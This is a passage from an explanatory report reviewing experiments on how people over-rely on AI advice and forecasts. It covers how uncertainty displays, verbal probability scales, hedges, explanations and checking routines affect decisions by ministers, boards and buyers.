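The evidence on whether time pressure increases over-trust is mixed. The pathology experts relied more on the AI when they had a time limit. Negative consultations were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with no limit (72% against 75%). The limit did make it harder to recover from a wrong answer. Across all three of their experiments, people given a wrong answer reached the right one 6% of the time under time pressure, compared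 with about 18% without it. Some people under time pressure doubted the chatbot but had no time to solve the puzzle themselves.

Rewards and feedback reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. But they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. The film experiments offered money without immediate feedback, and people asked for advice slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Study 2). Their accuracy improved but stayed well below that of people without AI.

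Convenience also affects whether people use advice. In some rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri's players had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 players did not obtain it in any of those ten rounds, and three obtained it every time. An awkward login may therefore keep people from using a good forecast even when they trust it.

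People also differ in how readily they defer to AI. Shaw and Nave found that participants who reported more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have raised their reported trust. The pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Experience can therefore protect people against bad advice, but it can also lead them to reject good advice, as Logg found with forecasting professionals.

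### How far this applies to ministers and boards

None of these experiments tested ministers or company boards. Most participants were online volunteers or students who worked alone on small tasks for little pay. The pathologists and product managers were professionals, but neither group made a decision with real consequences.

A minister has some protections that these participants lacked. She usually has more than 30 seconds, advisers who may disagree with the forecast, and a parliament that can ask her to explain herself. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on automated aids. But accountability could also encourage reliance, because an official who turns out wrong can blame the department's approved AI forecast only if she followed it.

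In other ways her position is worse. She rarely gets quick feedback, which was part of what helped people in the puzzle experiment. She can't yet check a forecast for 2030, and a wrong probability is especially hard to notice because, as the earlier calculation showed, it takes about 200 forecasts to tell whether "5%" events really happen 15% of the time. She may also see a figure in a briefing without knowing that it came from an AI, in which case she can't adjust her trust in AI at all.

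The laboratory advice was also wrong far more often than a good AI forecaster's would be, so Shaw and Nave's 80% isn't an estimate of the share of bad forecasts a board's members would follow. A reliable system's errors would be rarer but might be harder to catch, since people tend to check automated systems less as their trust grows.

An organisation can measure how much its own staff rely on a given type of AI forecast instead of using a figure from laboratory studies. Staff would record their estimates before and after seeing the AI's. Once enough outcomes are known, they can calculate how much weight they gave the AI's estimates and how much weight would have produced the most accurate results. This is feasible for monthly grain prices, but not for a scenario set in 2045.

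## Does stating the uncertainty improve how people use a forecast?

Stating uncertainty usually helps when it is given as a number that readers can use to make a decision. In weather experiments, people who saw the probability of frost made better choices than people who saw only a temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. The results for AI systems are mixed. People rely less on a chatbot that hedges, but they often reject its right answers along with its wrong ones.

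Some of these experiments measure whether readers trust a number or whoever published it. Others measure whether readers can explain what the number means, and fewer measure whether people make better decisions. Trust, understanding and decision quality don't always rise or fall together. If a ministry adds a range to its wheat forecast, a grain buyer may trust the forecast less, which is an improvement if she had trusted it too much. Or she may understand the range perfectly and still buy what she would have bought without it.

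### Trust

Many scientists and officials fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested this. In one text, readers learned that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

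Across the first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The first effect is small. If trust follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw no range would trust the number more than a randomly chosen reader who saw one about 54% of the time. The equivalent figure for the verbal statement is 65%. Trust in the source barely changed with a range (−0.03) and fell slightly with a verbal statement (−0.21).

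The fifth experiment involved 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article about unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the headline figure of 3.9% noticed the uncertainty, but their trust did not change measurably.

The verbal statement also gave less information than the numerical one, which weakens the common reading of this result, that numbers are better than words. Readers learned that the figure might be wrong but not by how much, so it was sensible to trust it less. The experiments also used statistics about the present, and a range may surprise people less in a forecast, which they already expect to be uncertain.

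When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around a number, readers thought the number about equally uncertain each time. They seemed to notice that there was a range without taking in how wide it was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. That is a problem for forecasts, where most of the information is in the width. The two wheat intervals calculated earlier, €141 to €339 and €121 to €359, might give a reader the same impression, although the first leaves out a source of error.

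### Decisions about frost

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested decisions directly in 2012. Their participants ran an imaginary road-maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the roads froze, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting costs less on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%.

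The manager can't tell from a forecast of one degree above freezing whether the probability of frost is above or below 17%. Participants who also saw that probability salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't have. They also trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only temperatures became reluctant to act on them, and showing the probabilities reduced this reluctance.

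Some participants instead received only advice on whether to salt the roads, similar to an official weather warning. Advice alone did not improve their decisions, but participants who received both the advice and the probability made the best decisions. In a later experiment by the same researchers, people who had experienced many false alarms followed the advice less, and adding a probability made them follow it more. This may be because a manager who reads "30% chance of frost, salt the roads" knows that a frost-free night doesn't prove the advice wrong.

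The task suited probabilities unusually well. Participants knew the cost and the penalty, faced the same choice many times and soon learned the actual weather. A minister choosing the size of a grain reserve may not agree with her colleagues on what a shortage would cost, and without that figure she can't tell whether a 15% chance of one is high enough to act on.

### What "likely" means

Many organisations state probabilities in words and publish a scale that defines the words. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has one, and American intelligence agencies have another in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for their analysts.

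| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The IPCC also uses "more likely than not" for anything above 50%, "extremely likely" for 95% or more, and "extremely unlikely" for 5% or less. Its bands overlap, so "likely" covers any chance of at least 66%, while each intelligence band starts where the previous one ends. An event with a 40% chance is "about as likely as not" in a climate report and "unlikely" in an intelligence briefing. If an AI-written scenario calls an export ban "likely", the reader can't tell which scale, if any, the word follows.

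Readers don't follow the scales well either. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues had people read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each conveyed. Participants took the terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, putting "very likely" below 90% and "very unlikely" above 10%. Their answers varied widely and depended partly on their views about climate change. Giving them the scale to consult helped little.

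Budescu and a larger team repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014 and again found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than intended. This time some people saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their readings came closer to the official meaning and they distinguished the terms better, so a definition seems to work better beside the word than in an appendix. Many of their answers still fell outside the intended range.

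Expressing a probability in words also loses information that a decision may need. The ministry in the earlier example needs to know whether the chance of a price spike is above 10%, but Directive 203 puts both 6% and 19% under "very unlikely". Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) measured this loss using nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events from a tournament. Rounding the forecasts into a few verbal bands made them less accurate, and the best forecasters' accuracy fell the most.

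Numerical forecasts can be ambiguous too if the event isn't clearly defined. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities in 2005 what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant, many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. "A 25% chance of a wheat crisis" is ambiguous because "crisis" is undefined. Forecasters can avoid this by specifying a price and date, as in "a 25% chance that wheat will trade above €300 a tonne on 30 June".

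### Ranges, fan charts, dots and storm tracks

The wheat projection centred on €240 with a standard deviation of €72 can be presented in several forms. One is a *range*, such as the 90% interval of €121 to €359. A range is compact, but it doesn't show that prices near the middle are more likely than prices near the ends, or how likely a price above €300 is.

People can also misread what the ends of an interval stand for. In an experiment published in 2013, Sonia Savelli and Joslyn drew 80% intervals for the next day's temperatures on a chart with a key. About a third of the people who saw the chart thought the ends of an interval were the daytime high and the night-time low, so they read a statement of uncertainty as two definite forecasts. Fewer people made this mistake when they read the interval as text.

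A *fan chart* shows the range over time as bands of colour that widen and fade further into the future. The Bank of England has used them for inflation since 1996. Readers can see at a glance that uncertainty grows, but reading a probability off the chart is hard because they have to compare areas of different shades.

*Frequencies* turn the probability into a count, such as "wheat ends above €300 in 20 of 100 simulated seasons". A dot plot shows the count as a picture, for example with 20 dots along a price scale, each standing for a 5% chance. If four dots are above €300, the buyer can see that the chance is 20%. Michael Fernandes and colleagues (2018) tested such plots in a game about when to leave for a bus, in which players lost money by waiting at the stop or by missing the bus. Players with dot plots made better decisions than players who saw only a predicted arrival time.

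Forecasters can also show *sampled outcomes*, which are individual futures drawn at random from the model. Studies of hurricane forecasts have compared this format with a summary, the US National Hurricane Center's cone, which shows where the storm's centre may go. The agency has long drawn the cone so that about two-thirds of past forecast errors would fit inside it. Because the cone widens, some viewers think the storm is expected to grow. Others assume that anywhere outside the cone is safe, although the storm's centre leaves it about a third of the time.

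Ian Ruginski, Lace Padilla and colleagues compared the cone with a map of many possible tracks in experiments published in 2016 and 2017. People who saw separate tracks were less likely to think the storm was growing. But they made a new mistake, judging a place to be in more danger if a track ran through it. The tracks were a random sample, so a town just beside one was in practically the same danger.

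A set of scenarios can lead readers to make the same error, because there are usually only a few and each describes a single course of events. An official whose ministry appears in one of them may prepare for that course of events and neglect others that are about as likely.

These pictures add no information to the forecast. A language-model forecaster that outputs only "25%" provides no distribution to plot as dots. A vendor could instead plot the answers from ten runs. That chart would look much the same, but it would show only how much the answers vary between runs.

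### What readers infer from an AI's wording

Most chatbots don't display a probability with an answer, so people judge its reliability from the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer after different opening phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The figure for "I'm pretty sure it's", which means much the same as "I'm fairly sure it's", was 52%. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" could be chance.

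Such wording would be useful if it matched the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people and three models that are now old. They calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants did not see. Participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the model's answer was correct.

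The models' token probabilities and the readers' estimates can be compared by pairing a random right answer with a random wrong one and checking which has the higher confidence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The right answer had the higher token probability in 75% to 78% of pairs, but readers gave it the higher estimate in only 59% or 60%. The models' explanations had left out much of the available information about which answers were doubtful.

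Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so two of the models got only 50% and 55% right. This may explain part of the overestimate, because someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

In a second experiment, the team varied both the stated certainty and the length of the explanations. For one model, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words. Readers were more confident when explanations were longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They picked the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest. A minister may therefore feel surer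 of a forecast that comes with ten pages of reasoning than of one that comes as a single line, even if the pages don't make it more reliable.

Displaying the confidence separately has had only small effects so far. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. Some answers came with a label ("high confidence" or "low confidence") or a percentage (85% or 30%), which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The difference should have been much larger if people believed the displays.

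Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One assumed the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Most said they preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, yet participants in the experiment gave answers with percentages the lowest trust ratings.

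The confusion is worse when a forecast contains two such figures. "A 70% chance of an export ban, with 85% confidence" could mean that the forecaster trusts the model behind the 70%, that the true chance is near 70%, or that a ban is 85% likely. For this reason, Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

### Hedging right and wrong answers alike

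If an AI hedges everything, people may trust all of its answers less. Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right and on what people do instead of relying on it.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge. Compared with seeing no hedges, seeing first-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more questions correctly. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

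It may seem odd that hedges placed at random improved accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so for an AI that is right half the time:

accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong answers rejected)

If hedging had lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, accuracy would not have changed. It rose, so participants must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They couldn't have learned from the hedges which answers were wrong, but they were free to follow the AI's links or search elsewhere, and the hedges probably prompted some of them to check. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also traced the gain to people relying less on wrong answers.

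If the AI were more accurate and people had no time to check its answers, the same hedges could make people less accurate. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and people accept 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If general hedging leads them to accept only 70%, their accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%.

A hedge is more useful if it appears mainly on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks and places it. The AI had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time. The 210 participants read the exchange, usually without seeing the board, and decided whether to accept each placement.

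| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

Participants who received the original messages accepted right and wrong placements equally often. A plain description of the piece helped considerably, because participants could compare it with what the person had asked for. Hedges on known errors helped further, and participants who received them did about as well as people who could see the board.

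No real system could place hedges that way, because doing so requires knowing which of its answers are wrong. The more realistic version hedged whenever the AI's own estimates were spread over several pieces. It did no better than the plain description. People also rejected more of the correct placements, though that difference could be chance. This version didn't help because its hedges were little more informative than random ones. Of the placements it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements.

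Hedging only some answers may also make people trust the others more. People accepted 62% of the wrong placements that this rule failed to flag, compared with 56% of the same placements when no answers were hedged. This difference is also small enough to be chance, but the pattern resembles the omission errors described earlier.

Even well-placed hedges don't improve people's answers if they have no better answer of their own. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the cases where the wording had matched the model's confidence. In those cases, readers estimated the AI's chance of being right more accurately and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. The questions were hard, and most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would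 have been right 39% of the time.

A ministry with a doubtful forecast often doesn't have to replace it with its own guess. It can buy a smaller reserve, pay for a second opinion or wait a month. These options are more useful when the stated uncertainty separates reliable forecasts from unreliable ones.

People can also learn to correct for a misleading display. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds in which they saw only an AI's stated confidence and had to say whether its answer was right. After each round, they were told whether it was. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as for people with a well-calibrated AI. They had learned to treat a stated confidence of 70% from this AI as a sign that its answer was wrong.

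People found the AI's stated confidence much harder to use when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group never learned to use it properly.

The experiment made learning easy. Feedback was immediate, and the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who used them perfectly would have been correct 97% of the time. A board that receives one forecast a month, each settled within weeks, would need more than four years to see 50 results, and the vendor would probably have changed the underlying model several times by then.

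### Experts and policymakers

Professionals misread verbal probabilities too. In 1951 the CIA's estimates office told policymakers that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official there, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

Intelligence officers have often resisted giving probabilities as numbers because they fear that precise figures will make leaders reckless. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in 2017 in survey experiments with national security professionals, who read about hypothetical operations and decided whether to support them. Those who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to approve risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who saw probabilities in words. But when the professionals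 estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the poorer forecasters.

These experiments measured what professionals said they would do about hypothetical operations. It's uncertain whether their caution would have led to better results, because hypothetical operations have no outcomes and an operation can be worth the risk.

Policymakers may share the public's tendency to overlook the width of a range. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed officials and development staff results from studies of aid programmes, with confidence intervals, and asked how the results changed their expectations. The participants treated results with wide intervals as nearly as informative as those with narrow ones. They also changed their expectations more in response to good news than to bad.

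Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended abolishing its fan charts. He judged that they had weak foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and received little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios with its central forecast instead, to show how its policy might respond if the economy developed differently. These scenarios would give readers more detail about what could go wrong, but less information about how likely it is.

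## Do explanations, sources and checking routines reduce over-reliance?

Some of these measures reduce over-reliance, mostly by making an AI's errors easier to see or by making people think before they see its answer. Explanations alone usually lead people to accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Several of the measures that reduce over-reliance also lead people to reject good advice. Most of the experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, whereas no one yet knows the outcome when a minister reads a forecast.

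Rejecting more of an AI's answers can do more harm than good when the AI is usually right, as the earlier hedging example showed. If an AI is right 80% of the time, rejecting an extra 5% of its right answers lowers accuracy by as much as rejecting an extra 20% of its wrong ones can raise it.

Researchers disagree about whether over-reliance or under-reliance on AI is more common. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) write in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is the most frequent outcome in experiments. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common, though results differed widely between settings.

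### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who see an AI's reasons can notice when those reasons are bad. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It always showed its confidence, and for some participants it also explained its answer, for example by highlighting the most telling words in a review.

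The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation got 88%. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes in that task on their own.

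Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. They had people find the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted, which reduced over-reliance in large mazes, where finding the route unaided was slow, but not in small or medium ones. A written route ("left, left, up, right") did not help even in large mazes. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the AI's wrong answers, though only 15 people saw this version.

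Errors in these mazes were unusually easy to find because every wrong route went through a wall, whereas a forecast's rationale rarely contains anything so clearly impossible.

Newer experiments give mixed results too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations like these help overall if the AI is usually right, but the results don't show that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

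Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the best kind of support depended on the task. They first asked 27 people to work out the missing picture in visual puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and stayed about the same (48.8%) when they then saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

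On LSAT questions, explanations written by the AI helped a great deal. The AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
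| The answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the last group scored above the 60% they would have got by always copying the AI. The theory of Vasconcelos and colleagues may explain why. A reader can check a verbal argument against the text of an LSAT question, but matching a written description to a picture is harder. However, different language models wrote the explanations for the two tasks, which could also account for the difference. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.

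A forecast's rationale is also a verbal argument, but unlike an LSAT question, a question about next year's wheat price doesn't contain everything needed to check the argument.

### Visible workings

Another idea is to show people how the model calculates its answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same model estimates, but some people also saw the formula, including how much each bathroom or square foot added to the price.

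People who saw a model's formula with only two inputs were better at predicting the model's estimates. But they were no more likely to follow the model, even though following it more closely would have made them more accurate. Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching large errors. The model's estimates were much too high for two apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and in the first experiment, people who saw the formula corrected these estimates less than people who didn't.

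The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference. A vendor could therefore help users more by warning them when a case is unlike the past data than by publishing every coefficient.

Breaking advice into parts can also increase over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw separate advice for each type of data the AI had used overrode wrong advice less often.

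### Sources and visible inconsistencies

Links to sources give readers something to check besides the AI's own account. In 2025 Sunnie Kim, who led the experiment on hedged medical answers described earlier, published a study of how explanations, sources and inconsistencies affected 308 people's reliance on a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

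Vendors could stop hiding contradictions, though none would add them on purpose. If ten runs of a forecaster give incompatible reasons, a single polished summary removes a warning that readers could have used.

A fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, while people who used its explanations tended to report relying more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to use the evidence.

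Reading sources takes time, and the sources cited in a forecast support its facts but not its probability. A reader can use a link to a drought report to confirm that there is a drought, but not that the chance of wheat trading above €300 is 25%.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Medicine and aviation use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Designers of AI tools have borrowed the idea, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). The best-known test is Zana Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for pictured meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

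Overall, these routines reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the routines also made people reject more correct suggestions, and that people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The routines helped people who enjoy thinking hard the most, so they may do little for the readers who need them most.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment adds some support. People estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected its errors better than people shown the formula in the first two experiments. They may have noticed the odd layouts before the formula could distract them.

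For a single important forecast, writing down an estimate before seeing the AI's takes a few minutes and gives the organisation the before-and-after record it needs to measure how much staff rely on AI. A planner can do the same with scenarios by listing the main risks before opening the AI's list. This should guard against omission errors, because she will notice any risk on her list that is missing from the AI's, though none of these experiments tested this.

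The routine can also make people stick to a bad first guess. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

### Feedback, accountability and pay

Feedback can help people learn when to trust an AI, but it isn't always enough. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research from 2019 in which people who understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses performed better with it, even though the AI was no more accurate. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people learned within 50 rounds to correct for an overconfident AI. Bansal and colleagues told people after every question whether they had been right, but explanations still increased their acceptance of wrong answers on two of the three tasks.

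Feedback on single forecasts can also backfire, because people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. It is safer to summarize results over many forecasts. A board learns much more from "Of 200 events given a 5% chance, 30 happened" than from the latest miss. The main drawback is having to wait for enough outcomes.

Accountability has helped in experiments with both automated aids and forecasts. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors of automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) studied more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament and found that those who had to answer for their forecasts were more accurate. Answering for results improved accuracy more than answering for the quality of their reasoning,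 and the gap grew over time.

The tournament did not involve AI advice, but it shows a difficulty with long-range scenarios. Officials can't be held accountable for the results of a scenario set in 2045 while they are still in office, which leaves only the less effective kind of accountability.

Paying people for accuracy also reduces over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a new payment scheme reduced over-reliance among 180 people. The film-question experiments showed that payment doesn't eliminate the problem. Bansal and colleagues even set a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the AI, since it required 90% accuracy on the reviews and the AI was right on 84%.

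### Asking several AI tools

People often recommend putting the same question to several AI tools. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in Japan. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They made an initial prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final one. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote the reasons for their advice.

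With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task, but did not change significantly on the reoffending task. Five advisers brought no further improvement. On the dating task, even people with three advisers typically did worse than if they had always copied any one of them, so they were still under-using the advice.

The table shows what people with three advisers did when their first prediction differed from the majority's.

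| Task | Switched to a right majority: all agreed | Switched to a right majority: two to one | Kept own right answer: all agreed | Kept own right answer: two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three advisers were wrong about income, people who had already committed to a correct answer gave it up about four times in five. Deciding first is therefore weak protection when all the advisers agree.

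Following a unanimous panel can still be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, then when they agree on a yes-or-no question the chance that they are right is:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 = 93%

If three chatbots are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, an answer they all agree on has a 93% chance of being right. If they always make the same errors, the chance is still 70%. Language models' errors are strongly correlated, as the World Cup forecasts showed, so a minister who consults three chatbots may feel 93% sure when she should be little more than 70% sure.

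Disagreement between tools may be more useful to her. When people had five advisers, a single dissenter made them less likely to follow the majority on questions about reoffending and dating. But three-to-two splits lowered people's confidence without improving their accuracy, and five sets of reasons take longer to read than one. She will probably learn more by asking why one tool disagrees than by counting how many agree.

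A second AI can also audit the first one's work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, but some also rejected many good ones. As the first AI's account of its checks grew longer, the share of good recommendations rejected by the most affected model rose from 58% to 96%. Two more advanced models barely changed. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced the false alarms.

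The auditors' task was easier than checking a forecast, because the review that exposed each error was always in front of them.

### Checking a forecast before the outcome

Readers can't yet check a forecast of next June's wheat price, but the forecast also relies on claims that are already true or false. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 5% chance that wheat will trade above €300 on 30 June. Its rationale is that the inflation-adjusted price was above that level on the same date in two of the past 40 years, and that grain stocks are normal.

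A grain buyer can check the *inputs* by finding out whether the stock figure is current. She can check the *base rate* by counting the years herself. If she finds six in forty instead of two, the base rate is 15%, which is above the 10% at which she should fill the reserve. Forty years give only a rough estimate, but the error is large enough to send the forecast back. She can also check the *reasoning*, for example whether normal stocks justify a forecast below the base rate.

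Ideally, the person who counts the years won't have seen the AI's 5% estimate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some indirect support for this, based on 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them more accurate only where the AI was right. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers.

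These checks can show that a forecast is poorly supported, but a forecast that passes them may still be wrong. For example, they will miss an export ban that neither the AI nor the buyer has thought of. The rationale may also have had little to do with the probability the AI gave, in which case correcting the rationale won't show what the probability should be.

If each check takes half an hour, checking 200 forecasts would take 100 hours. The buyer can save time by checking only the forecasts close enough to her 10% threshold that a plausible error could change her decision.

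## What do existing standards and laws require to be disclosed?

A buyer can check a forecast's inputs and base rate only if the vendor discloses them. Intelligence agencies, government analysts and medical researchers have standards that require much of this information, but a vendor can ignore most of them because they are professional guidance or bind only public bodies. The EU's AI Act is a law, but its detailed duties apply to a list of uses that doesn't include general forecasting or scenario planning. A vendor can therefore sell a ministry a probability without any of this information, unless the contract or the ministry's own rules require it.

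### Intelligence reports

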